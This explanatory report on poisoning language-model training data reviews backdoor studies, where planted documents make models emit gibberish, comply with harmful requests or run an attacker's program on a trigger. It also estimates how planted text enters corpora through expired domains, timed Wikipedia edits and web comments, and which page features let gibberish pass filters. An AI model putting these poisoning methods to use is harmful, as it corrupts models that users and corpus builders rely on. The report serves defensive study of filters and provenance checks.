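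In the test that compared checkpoints, the model needed about 4,000 planted examples (four batches of 1,024), not 250. Fewer may be enough in a real corpus, where planted text would be thinly spread, because the team found that the model learned less from examples packed densely into a batch.

For fine-tuning, they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. They varied the amount of data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and fitted a formula to the results:

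success rate = 0.86 × (1/*n*)^(0.86^*β*)

Here *n* is the number of training examples and *β* is the number of poisoned ones. By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. A hundred times as much data requires only about four more poisoned examples. The researchers warned that many other formulas would fit equally well, so this one is unreliable outside the range they tested.

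### Whether a backdoor survives more training

A model usually gets a lot of clean training after it has trained on the planted documents. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text, the German backdoor weakened slowly. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the planted examples, and they couldn't explain why. Clean fine-tuning had a larger effect. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success to almost zero.

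They also imitated safety training by fine-tuning the German-switching models on German questions with English answers. This removed nearly all of the backdoor from Pythia. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had learned the backdoor during fine-tuning, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. But these examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a company that doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't choose its examples so well.

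Souly and colleagues did not fine-tune their 72 gibberish models, but Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the backdoor could survive fine-tuning. The smallest dose that clearly worked for Zhang and colleagues was 0.001% of 100 billion tokens, or one million tokens. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is less than half that dose but about four times the next dose down, 100,000 tokens.

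### A more complex behaviour needs more documents

Anthropic, whose researchers took part in Souly and colleagues' study, wrote that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly notes that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to leak data. Souly and colleagues also trained their models on at most 40 tokens per parameter, compared with 600 for DeepSeek V4.

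Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, downloading and running a program from the attacker's website. They pretrained three models on FineWeb with planted documents, then gave them three stages of clean training to turn them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor's two triggers were a rare string of characters and any file path containing a particular company's name, which could come up in ordinary work.

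The researchers first planted about 500,000 short documents, or 0.1% of the tokens. With the company name as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. All three were trained on the same amount of text, so in this experiment larger models were more vulnerable.

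Smaller doses usually had little or no effect. The table shows the same measure after all three stages of clean training. A dash means the team did not run that combination.

| Planted documents | Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Rare string | 0% | 0% | – |
| 250 | Company name | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,500 | Rare string | 0.1% | – | 1.4% |
| 2,500 | Company name | 0% | 0% | – |
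| 50,000 | Rare string | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

These documents averaged about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 in Souly and colleagues' study, so 2,500 of them contain about as much text as 250 of the others. Even after accounting for length, an amount that reliably trained models to produce gibberish in that study had almost no effect here.

The results don't establish whether the required number stays constant as models grow, because each figure comes from a single training run. With the rare string, 50,000 documents worked better in the 1.7-billion-parameter model than 500,000 did in the main experiment, where the average was 4.0%. Chance was presumably a large part of the reason. But the experiment does show that some backdoors need more than 250 documents.

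### When the share still matters

Planted junk can also make a model worse at everything, and the damage then depends on its share of the data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared models trained on corrupted and clean data. They found that

relative rise in perplexity on clean text ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*

where *ε* is the corrupted share, and *C* and *a* change with the model's size and the length of training. Someone trying to do this kind of damage would presumably need more text for a larger corpus.

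A false claim about a real subject competes with honest pages about it, so the number of planted documents needed probably depends on how much others have written about that subject. For *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues planted medical falsehoods in a training dataset. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a dose of 0.001% increased harmful answers by 4.8%, while scores on standard benchmarks did not change. A result from one dose can't show whether the effect depended on the number of planted documents or on their share of the dataset.

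Alber and colleagues also built a program that checks a model's answers against a database of medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. This kind of check looks for false claims directly, but it needs a reliable database on the subject.

### Planted text that a quality classifier caught

Zhang, Souly and Hu's teams all put their documents straight into the training data, so none of them tested whether a filter would have removed the documents. Zhang's team thought a perplexity filter might catch their gibberish, but they expected the documents for context extraction and belief manipulation to pass most filters because those were written in ordinary English.

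Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) tested a filter in *Winter Soldier*, which describes a way for a dataset's owner to prove that someone trained a model on the data. They used an optimisation method to generate texts that taught a model to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although the secret itself appeared nowhere in the data. This worked on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, with planted text making up less than 0.005% of the tokens.

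Searching the corpus for the secret would have found nothing. But the researchers had not tried to disguise the generated texts, which were jumbles of words and punctuation, and a standard quality classifier from Nvidia rated all of them low quality. The researchers also suggested filtering by perplexity, but they gave no perplexity figure for ordinary text, so it's unclear how much good text such a filter would remove.

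A classifier would probably do worse against Hu and colleagues' documents, which imitated forum answers, manuals and programmers' notes. The most effective ones stated the rule in ordinary prose, which also gives a filter less to recognise. In the largest model, with the company name as the trigger, these documents succeeded on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 3.2% for documents that imitated chatbot conversations.

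### What a fixed number means for filters

Each spam message that gets through does its own small amount of harm, so a filter that catches 95% of spam prevents about 95% of the nuisance. With the gibberish backdoor, 100 planted documents do almost nothing, but 250 are enough to make it work. Suppose 10,000 planted documents reach a filter. If it catches 95% of them, 500 get through and the backdoor works about as well as it would with no filter. If it catches 99%, only 100 get through and the attack probably fails. Hu and colleagues concluded that filters would have to catch almost every planted document.

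A corpus builder can tolerate many false positives. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the 13-billion-parameter model's training data contained about 260 million documents. A detector that caught the 250 planted documents but also wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the rest would remove about 260,000 good documents, and losing those would hardly affect the model.

It is harder to know whether a filter has worked. Backdoors barely affect benchmark scores, which Penedo and colleagues used to choose FineWeb's filtering rules. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. A rule that removed every planted document would look no better on these benchmarks than one that removed none. Users also can't report a backdoor unless they happen to use its trigger.

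Anthropic still considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because attackers have to choose their documents before the defender inspects the data and the finished model. The defender can keep running new detectors on an archived crawl, but deleting a planted document after training does not remove what the model learned from it.

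## How planted text gets into a training corpus

An outsider can't put documents directly into the training data the way Souly and colleagues did. The planted text has to be on the page when a crawler or downloader fetches it, and then get through extraction and filtering.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to get planted text into a training corpus. An attacker can change what is at a web address after a dataset lists it but before someone downloads it, or make a bad edit to Wikipedia that gets copied before anyone removes it.

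### Expired domains

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and anyone who wants to train on the pictures has to download them from the original sites. Publishing only the list saves storage and avoids some copyright and privacy problems. But a domain name expires when its owner stops paying for it, and then anyone can register it. The new owner can put a different picture at the old address, and everyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the new picture with the old caption.

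Carlini and colleagues checked ten datasets for pictures hosted on expired domains. They found that 0.71% of the 408 million pictures listed in LAION-400M were on such domains. By buying some of these domains for $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the dataset, or about 40,000 pictures. Older datasets were generally more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed. But COYO-700M, which took nearly a year to collect, was vulnerable on the day it came out. An attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its pictures for $1,000.

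To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers registered six expired domains from each one and logged the requests, without serving any pictures. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate test on their own computers, they tried to make an image model mislabel ten chosen pictures. For each one, they replaced 1,000 of LAION-400M's pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The attack worked on six of the ten.

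They also looked for signs that someone had already done this, by searching two datasets for domains that had changed hands and begun to serve different pictures. The only match belonged to a speculator showing adverts. That search predates the organised campaigns that now target AI crawlers.

Text corpora are less exposed to this attack. Common Crawl stores the text it fetches, so buying a domain later can't change an old snapshot. The buyer could still get text into future snapshots, and might benefit from the old site's reputation. Google's 2024 policy on expired domains targets spammers who benefit in the same way.

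The defence for image lists is to publish a hash of every picture, so that a downloader can discard any picture whose hash no longer matches. This stops the attack completely, but it also throws away a lot of good data. CC3M, a dataset from 2018, lists 3.3 million pictures. Of these, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the others had presumably been resized or compressed again.

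Six of the datasets now publish hashes, and Carlini and colleagues added an optional check to the most popular download tool. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. One criticism in peer review was that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these checks.

### Wikipedia edits before a snapshot

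Wikipedia asks people not to crawl its live site and instead publishes copies of the whole encyclopedia, twice a month for the English edition. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit that is live when the copying process reaches the article stays in that copy permanently.

Copying English Wikipedia takes nearly a day and follows a predictable order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually estimate to within about half an hour when an article would be copied. An attacker has to edit the article before then, but an edit made too early may be undone before the copy. Using 18 months of edit records to see how long bad edits last, they estimated that an attacker who best balanced these two risks could get bad edits into the copies of 6.5% of English articles.

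The researchers calculated this figure without making any edits. The calculation leaves out bans on vandals and limits on how fast one person can edit, and they did not expect anyone to reach 6.5% in practice. On the other hand, it allows only one attempt per article.

Of the 35 other Wikipedia language editions studied, 22 were easier to attack than the English one. The estimated share of articles an attacker could poison ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so it is easier to predict when each article will be copied. Builders of multilingual corpora also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia because they have less other text to use.

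Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia either copy articles in random order over 24 hours or hold each copy back for a day and apply any corrections from trusted moderators. Moderators take about 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism, so with random ordering, a bad edit made at a random time would stay out of the copy in about 90% of cases (1 − 2.5/24). As for the one-day delay, edit records show that moderators had undone about half of the bad edits after five minutes and 90% after a day. Neither change would stop an edit that moderators mistake for an honest one. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not report that the foundation changed how it copies articles.

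The damage this could do depends on how much of a corpus comes from Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues noted that Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the training data for OLMo, an open model, so bad edits to 6.5% of Wikipedia could affect nearly 0.3% of the whole corpus. That is almost three times the proportion they poisoned in their main experiments. Wikipedia's share of newer corpora can be far smaller.

### The odds for a planted comment

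Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open corpus. Nearly all of the rest come from ordinary web pages, some of which let strangers add text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) asked how often a planted comment would end up in a corpus. Spammers have posted comments to influence search engines for more than twenty years, but the comments in this study are meant to influence language models.

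They estimated the inclusion probability, which is the chance that text planted on a web page reaches the final corpus. They did this by multiplying the chances of passing each stage:

| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes the heuristic filters | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
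| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All five | 0.13% |

The last three stages together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them.

The first figure comes from a scan of 181,857 pages in a Common Crawl snapshot from late 2025. For the other stages, Graf and colleagues avoided posting on real websites by replacing real comments in saved copies of pages with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through Dolma 3's pipeline.

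Souly and colleagues needed 250 planted documents for their gibberish backdoor. With an inclusion probability of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 documents into the corpus. But an attacker loses very little by skipping a page that has no comments. About 4% of the comments that the attacker manages to place reach the corpus (71.9% × 5.5%), so 250 documents take about 6,300 placed comments.

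The pipeline stops about 96% of the comments that an attacker actually places. It stops 99.87% of attempts on random pages, which is about the rate Google claims for Gmail's spam filter, but mostly because those pages had nothing to filter. If a filter stopped 99.9% of placed comments, an attacker would have to place 250,000 to get 250 through.

The attack is probably harder than these numbers suggest. A page can show comments without accepting new ones from strangers. In a larger count from the same crawl, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments (23%) had forms that anyone could use without an account. If only those pages count, an attacker choosing pages at random would need to try about 820,000. Some sites would also catch the comment with a spam filter or hold it for approval, which the simulation left out.

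The second is length. Souly and colleagues used documents averaging 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words has about 50. If the total amount of planted text matters more than the number of documents, matching their 250 documents would take about 8,400 comments in the corpus, and so about 210,000 comments on the web. Nobody has tested the backdoor with so little planted text per document.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. But an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to reach that share, so the figure measures how much of the corpus is exposed, not how much one attacker is likely to plant.

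### Other pipelines

These figures all come from one pipeline, and pipelines differ widely in how much they keep. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran 1,904 raw Common Crawl pages through rebuilt versions of three other pipelines. The table's last column combines that paper's figures with the 71.9% extraction rate to estimate how many comments an attacker would have to place to get 250 into the corpus.

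| Pipeline | Raw pages kept | Comments needed |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 15.3% | 2,300 |
| FineWeb | 8.7% | 4,000 |
| DCLM | 0.2% | 170,000 |

These estimates are rough. They assume that pages with comments do as well as other pages, and that each pipeline's extraction tool keeps comments equally often. But the tools differ. For example, FineWeb's removes long lists of links that C4's method keeps. DCLM's 0.2% also represents only about four pages.

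Still, the differences are large enough to matter. A strict filter makes the attack more expensive even if it can't recognise planted text at all, because it discards nearly everything, including most of the good pages.

### Why better wording hardly helped

Suppose someone plants a false claim in a comment under the home baker's sourdough post, and the comment takes up fewer than 40 of the page's 1,000 words. The filters score the whole page, so their decision depends almost entirely on what the baker wrote.

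The results fit this explanation. Pages with their original comments survived filtering 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted comments, a difference Graf and colleagues did not consider significant. *Anti-AI in the Wild* also reports that, for three published poisoning attacks on other kinds of data, the poisoned and clean versions of the same items passed the filters at rates within 6.4 percentage points of each other. In some cases the poisoned version passed more often.

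Graf and colleagues then had the language model GPT-4.1 rewrite planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which earlier versions had passed. The comments made false claims about science, defamed public figures, or tried to confuse a model about who had built it. One that passed claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. Further rounds did not significantly raise survival, so the comments had not been failing because of poor wording.

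Feedback reduced the padding needed in Lowd and Meek's attacks on email filters from hundreds of words to as few as nine. A spammer writes the whole message, so every added word moves the score, while someone who comments on another person's page controls only a small part of the text.

This weakens one worry about open corpora, that attackers can practise on the published filters. Practice should help people who write whole pages much more than people who write comments. But the experiment varied only the wording of comments, so it doesn't show whether choosing pages more carefully would have helped.

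It also means that a more accurate quality classifier would not solve the problem. If the baker's post belongs in the corpus, an accurate classifier should keep it, and the comment stays in with it.

### Adverts that never reach the text

Adverts seem an unlikely way to plant text in Common Crawl, even though advertising networks place them automatically on thousands of sites. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in the crawl and found no text adverts. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. A browser fills them by running code when someone opens the page, and Common Crawl does not run that code.

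Some other crawlers load pages in a full browser, so the researchers did the same with 10,000 of the pages. Most of the ad slots then filled, but 76% of all slots held a separate frame whose contents stayed out of the page's own text. About 6% added text to the page, but the researchers found that all of it was either suggested topics from Google or stray code, and none came from an advertiser.

Advertising networks use separate frames to keep adverts from interfering with the pages around them. This protects training data only incidentally, and the protection could disappear if crawlers began to collect what is inside the frames. Adverts looked at least as promising as comments in theory, so the result shows why it is worth following planted text through every stage.

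### What rephrasing removes

Some builders have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them, as Su and colleagues did for Nemotron-CC. To test how rewriting affects planted text, Graf and colleagues added four kinds of it to pages that had already passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | Still there after rephrasing |
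|---|---|
| A trigger followed by gibberish | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a repeat of the prompt | 1.0% |
| A trigger in a harmful request | 6.7% |
| The harmful answer to that request | 70.0% |
| A claim that one product or company is better than another | 65.3% |

Rephrasing removed almost all of the gibberish and most of the triggers, as expected, since a model prompted to write good English should drop meaningless strings of characters. But the model is also supposed to preserve each paragraph's meaning, including any false claims. To get 250 plausible claims into the corpus, our attacker would need to place about 9,700 comments with rephrasing, compared with 6,300 without it.

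Rephrasing is a useful defence against backdoors that depend on odd text, but it would probably work less well against triggers made of ordinary words, such as the company name that Hu and colleagues used.

Rewriting also helps only partly as a defence for fine-tuning data. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, tested five backdoors on four models. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 74.6% of the time on average. Paraphrasing the training data lowered this to 41.0%, and showing the rewriting model similar harmless examples lowered it to 30.7%. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a hidden bias survived even after another model paraphrased every fine-tuning example.

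### Whether the bias survives fine-tuning

Planted comments matter only if they change the model that people eventually use. Graf and colleagues pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included planted claims favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They asked each model new questions about the same companies and measured how often it gave a higher probability to the answer the attacker wanted. The table shows the increase over a clean model, in percentage points, before and after fine-tuning on clean conversations.

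| Parameters | 0.001% planted: before | After | 0.1% planted: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, even the smallest dose clearly affected the larger models. Fine-tuning removed most of that effect. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the bias and the two largest kept less than 15%. These planted claims looked like chat transcripts. When the researchers removed the speaker labels, so that the text looked more like a real comment, the largest model kept no measurable bias.

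Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, had found that planted comparisons at the same 0.1% dose still influenced models of up to 7 billion parameters after fine-tuning. Both teams used text that looked like chat transcripts and measured the bias in much the same way, so the disagreement may come from their different fine-tuning data. Zhang's team also tested 100 comparisons, while Graf's tested three.

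The newer result is less certain than it looks because it rests on few comparisons. There were 20 test questions for each pair of companies, 60 in total, so a difference of 2 percentage points is little more than one question. The bias left in the largest models could be zero or several points. 1.3 billion parameters is also tiny by current standards, so the trend towards less bias in larger models may not continue.

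The experiment also doesn't show how many comments an attacker would need. Graf and colleagues set the dose as a share of the training text and trained larger models on more text, so a dose of 0.001% was about 26,000 tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. If the effect depends on the number of planted tokens, 520,000 tokens would take about 10,000 comments in the corpus, or around 260,000 placed on the web. If it depends on their share of the text, 0.001% of the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 would take about 3 million comments in the corpus, or 76 million placed on the web.

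Planted text's share of the training data probably matters more here than it does for a backdoor, because a claim about Boeing competes with everything else written about Boeing. So 6,300 comments is not a reliable estimate of how many it would take to change a model's answers about a subject.

### Checking where text came from

Since the filters can't tell planted comments from ordinary ones, Graf and colleagues propose three checks that corpus builders could make using other information. They did not test any of these checks.

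The first is to treat comments separately from the rest of the page. A builder could delete them all or filter them on their own, so a planted comment would no longer benefit from the quality of the page around it. Mishne, Carmel and Lempel's filter for comment spam also judged each comment separately. Deleting comments is the most direct fix, and most corpora could probably do without them. But it is hard to apply everywhere. On a forum, the public writes every post, and some posts are excellent training text, like the Reddit explanations that DCLM's classifier learned from.

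The second is to use provenance, meaning where a text came from, who controls the site and when the text appeared there. A builder could give less weight to pages where anyone can comment without an account. By the figures above, such pages make up only about 0.8% of the crawl, so dropping them all would remove very little text. Attackers could respond by opening accounts, as email spammers did, but each comment would then take more work.

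A reputation score for the whole site would not help much, because a stranger's comment would benefit from the good reputation the baker has earned. Spammers exploited the reputations of free email services and newspaper websites in the same way. Provenance is useful against comments only if it covers the separate parts of a page.

The third check is to compare crawls over time and flag pages with new comments. On its own, this would flag every active blog. Carlini and colleagues found that harmless changes were common when they searched LAION-400M for attackers. Within a year, 4.2 million of its 5.6 million domains had at least one changed picture. Changes became a useful warning only when the researchers combined them with a change of owner, which left very few cases to inspect.

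A delay might work better than a warning. A builder could keep a comment only if it was still there in a later crawl, which would give the site's owner time to delete spam. This is close to the proposal to hold back Wikipedia's snapshots for a day. The delay wouldn't help with abandoned blogs, where nobody deletes spam.

Website owners can also make it harder to plant text in comments by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, and moderating. WordPress, a system for running websites, appeared on 85% of the pages with comments, so a change to its default settings could protect many of those pages. Site owners have their own reasons to want less spam, but they gain nothing from protecting someone else's training data.

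For Common Crawl as a whole, Carlini and colleagues suggested trusting a claim only if it appears on many different websites. This would work against an attacker who owns a few domains, but it could backfire against planted comments, because a claim planted on thousands of unrelated sites would seem to have thousands of independent sources. Before applying this rule, the corpus builder would have to separate what each site's owner wrote from what visitors added.

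## Organised attempts to feed AI crawlers bad text

Graf and colleagues tested planted comments on saved copies of web pages, but other people are already publishing bad text on the live web for AI systems to collect. Some website owners do this to waste the time of crawlers that visit uninvited. The people behind a service called Poison Fountain want to damage AI models because they think machine intelligence threatens humanity. Members of a Reddit group invent stories to see whether AI systems will repeat them, and a pro-Russian network called Pravda spreads propaganda.

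*Anti-AI in the Wild* measured how much of this text reaches training data. The study first searched 931,640 posts in 25 Reddit communities and found 3,312 that discussed some action against AI. Only 151 of those were about poisoning text, code or training data in general. Far more were about Glaze and Nightshade, programs that artists use to alter their pictures so that image models can't learn from them properly. The search relied on keywords and missed most actions that don't involve a named tool.

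### Mazes for crawlers

In January 2025 a developer released Nepenthes, which traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages that load slowly and link to more pages. It generates the text with a Markov chain, which picks each word based on how often it follows the preceding words in a source text. Any few words in a row look normal, but the sentences make no sense.

Iocaine, another maze from the same month, produces titles, links and strings of words, but no article. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, has a maze called AI Labyrinth, but the researchers did not test it.

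The researchers did test how well Iocaine keeps a crawler occupied, by comparing it with an ordinary site that had similar pages and the same number of links on each. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In Iocaine's maze, each request turned up more than four new addresses on average, and the crawler still had 5,053 left to visit when the researchers stopped it after 1,500 requests. A maze can therefore waste a crawler's time even if a filter later discards every page.

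### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain supplies text and code that look normal but contain deliberate mistakes. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reported its launch in January 2026, but *Anti-AI in the Wild* dates its release to December 2025. On the project's website, its members say that they agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton about the threat from AI and "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". A source told The Register that the members work for major American AI companies.

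Participating website owners set up their servers to forward requests from AI crawlers to Poison Fountain, which generates a new response each time. The project depends heavily on one developer, who wrote more than half of the posts in its Reddit community and announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026.

The researchers collected 2,000 responses in August 2026, about half of them code. Three people checked a sample of 322 and found mistakes in 66.5% of the code and 69.6% of the text. One program recorded an empty value when it had something to save, and tried to save something when it had nothing. One sports report was about the Fort Worth Astros, a baseball team that doesn't exist. The researchers did not check ordinary code in the same way, so we can't tell how far 66.5% is above the normal rate.

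### What Common Crawl collected

The researchers found eight web addresses where people on Reddit said they were serving such material. They searched the six crawls that Common Crawl made between January and June 2026 and found output from three of the eight.

| Source | Times captured | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's home-made maze | 179 | 55 |

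The tools' developers ran all three of these sites. Of the other five addresses, one blocked AI crawlers and another returned only messages telling the crawler to slow down. The only Poison Fountain installation on the list run by someone other than the developers did not appear in Common Crawl.

Common Crawl had also stored 4,353 distinct documents from two sites belonging to Iocaine's developer. The researchers left these out of the main count because no Reddit post had mentioned the sites. Even with them, the total is about 4,900 documents. The AI companies' own crawlers may have collected more or less, but the companies don't publish what they fetch.

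The researchers searched FineWeb to find out whether any of this text had reached a finished corpus. FineWeb's crawls end in June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, so they looked for Nepenthes pages. They scanned the FineWeb documents from two crawls in which Common Crawl had captured 36 Nepenthes pages. Among more than 443 million documents, they found one such page. It describes something that "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", and FineWeb's language filter scored it 0.985 for English.

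One page is about what we would expect. When the researchers ran the archived maze pages from 2026 through a rebuilt version of FineWeb's pipeline, 3.0% survived, which works out to 1.08 pages out of 36.

### Why the filters remove most gibberish

People on Reddit disagree about whether these tools work. In 11 threads someone claimed that the tools' output gets past training-data filters, and in 16 someone expected the filters to remove it. The table shows the share of documents that passed through three rebuilt pipelines.

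| Documents | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iocaine pages | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Archived Nepenthes pages | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary raw web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

The pipelines also discard most real pages, so the low rates for the mazes don't necessarily show successful detection. DCLM kept a larger share of the Nepenthes pages than of the raw web, mainly because the maze is entirely in English and most of the web isn't.

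Iocaine's pages failed because they contain almost no text. FineWeb's extraction tool found nothing to keep on 1,999 of 2,000 pages. Nepenthes pages contain whole paragraphs. Nearly all of these pages passed Gopher's rules about word length, symbols and common words, because a Markov chain copies those features from its source. They mostly failed later, on FineWeb's own rules about line layout, C4's punctuation rule or DCLM's classifier.

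The blogger's maze is also Markov gibberish, but FineWeb's pipeline kept 69.1% of the maze's archived pages and C4's kept 63.6%. To find out why, the researchers copied the maze's page layout, filled it with their own gibberish and changed one feature at a time.

| Change to the page | Kept by FineWeb | Kept by C4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 49.2% |
| No full stops at the ends of paragraphs | 16.4% | 7.4% |
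| Shorter paragraphs | 0.3% | 17.9% |
| More symbols | 0.0% | 49.2% |
| Common words removed | 4.2% | 49.2% |
| 60 links instead of 5 | 91.9% | 28.6% |

Full stops changed the share of pages that survived FineWeb's filters more than fivefold, though the sentences were nonsense with or without them. C4 rejected about half of the unchanged pages because the researchers had generated the text from Victorian scientific writing, and its discussion of sexual selection contained words on C4's blocked-word list. DCLM's classifier rejected all of the unchanged pages, so a learned filter can catch this kind of text when simple rules don't.

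A perplexity filter would probably catch most of it too. Markov text is hard for a language model to predict because each sentence keeps changing direction. Only about 1% of Nepenthes pages passed such a filter once the researchers had removed the HTML code, which is very predictable. None of the three pipelines uses a perplexity filter. For now, they reject gibberish mostly because of how its pages are laid out, which the people who run the mazes could easily change.

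### Why faulty code gets through

A perplexity filter would not help against Poison Fountain, whose text was more predictable than real web writing (a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb). DCLM's classifier, used by itself, would have kept 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl.

FineWeb's full pipeline still removed most of the text, but almost entirely because of one Gopher rule, which requires most words to contain a letter. Poison Fountain usually imitates technical documentation, which is full of symbols and numbers. The same pipeline kept only 0.3% of real documentation from seven software projects. C4 has no such rule and kept about half of both the real and the faulty documentation, so neither pipeline was filtering out text because of its mistakes.

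For code, the researchers used the filters built for StarCoder2, an open programming model. These remove near-copies, automatically generated files, and files with very long lines or few letters and digits. The filters kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, a code-sharing site. Among the hand-checked samples, 66.5% had mistakes before filtering and 65.2% after.

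These filters never run the code or compare it with what it is supposed to do, so they can miss a tidy program that saves the wrong value. A syntax check would have caught little of Poison Fountain's code either, because 99.7% of it was syntactically valid.

The 93.6% figure applies only if Poison Fountain's code reaches a code repository, which may not have happened. StarCoder2's training data comes from repositories, but Poison Fountain sends its code to web crawlers, so someone would first have to upload it to a site like GitHub. A tool called Slopinator does this automatically, but the researchers did not test it. Code that stays on web pages must pass filters made for text, and C4's filters drop any page that contains a curly bracket.

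Checking for mistakes directly is difficult. One simple test looks for commands that don't exist in a language's standard library, but these were about as common in real Python files (3.8%) as in Poison Fountain's (3.4%). The researchers also gave six language models the same instructions as the human checkers. The best model agreed with the humans on 80% of the documents. Three models estimated the overall share of faulty documents about right, but partly by flagging the wrong ones. The strongest models available by late 2026 were not among the six and might do better, but running one on every file in a corpus would be expensive.

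### Whether any trained model has been damaged

Nobody has shown that any of these campaigns has damaged a trained language model. *Anti-AI in the Wild* trained no models on the material it collected.

The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor all taught the same response to the same trigger, whereas each mistake that the human checkers confirmed in Poison Fountain's output appeared only once in the 2,000 responses. The 564 documents in Common Crawl are therefore not directly comparable to those 250. A model that trains on one program with its logic reversed will also train on many programs that do the same thing correctly.

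The harm from scattered mistakes like these probably depends on their share of the training data, which is tiny so far. They might matter more for a rarely used programming library, where a few faulty examples could outnumber the good ones. Repeating the same mistakes would strengthen the attack but also give filters a pattern to search for. At present, each response is new, so a list of known bad documents would be useless.

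TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns that universities and small companies that depend on Common Crawl could be more exposed than the large companies the activists are trying to hurt, because they have fewer other sources of text.

### False stories that reach chatbots through search

The best-known successes rely on web search rather than training data. Many chatbots search the web while they write an answer, so a false page can affect what they say on the day it appears, without entering a training corpus or passing through its filters.

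In June 2026 the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI feature told people that Donald Trump had died of rabies after J.D. Vance bit him. Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) traces the story to r/poisonai, a Reddit group that makes up stories for AI systems to repeat. A fake news site that also seemed to rely on AI had published its own version, which apparently served as confirmation. DuckDuckGo's AI tools use models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral (Dellinger, *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, 2026). The hoax shows that DuckDuckGo's system relied on bad search results, but it gives no reason to think that any of those models had learned the story in training.

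The group has many potential contributors. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), which calls the group r/poison, reports that it had 46,000 followers seven months after it began.

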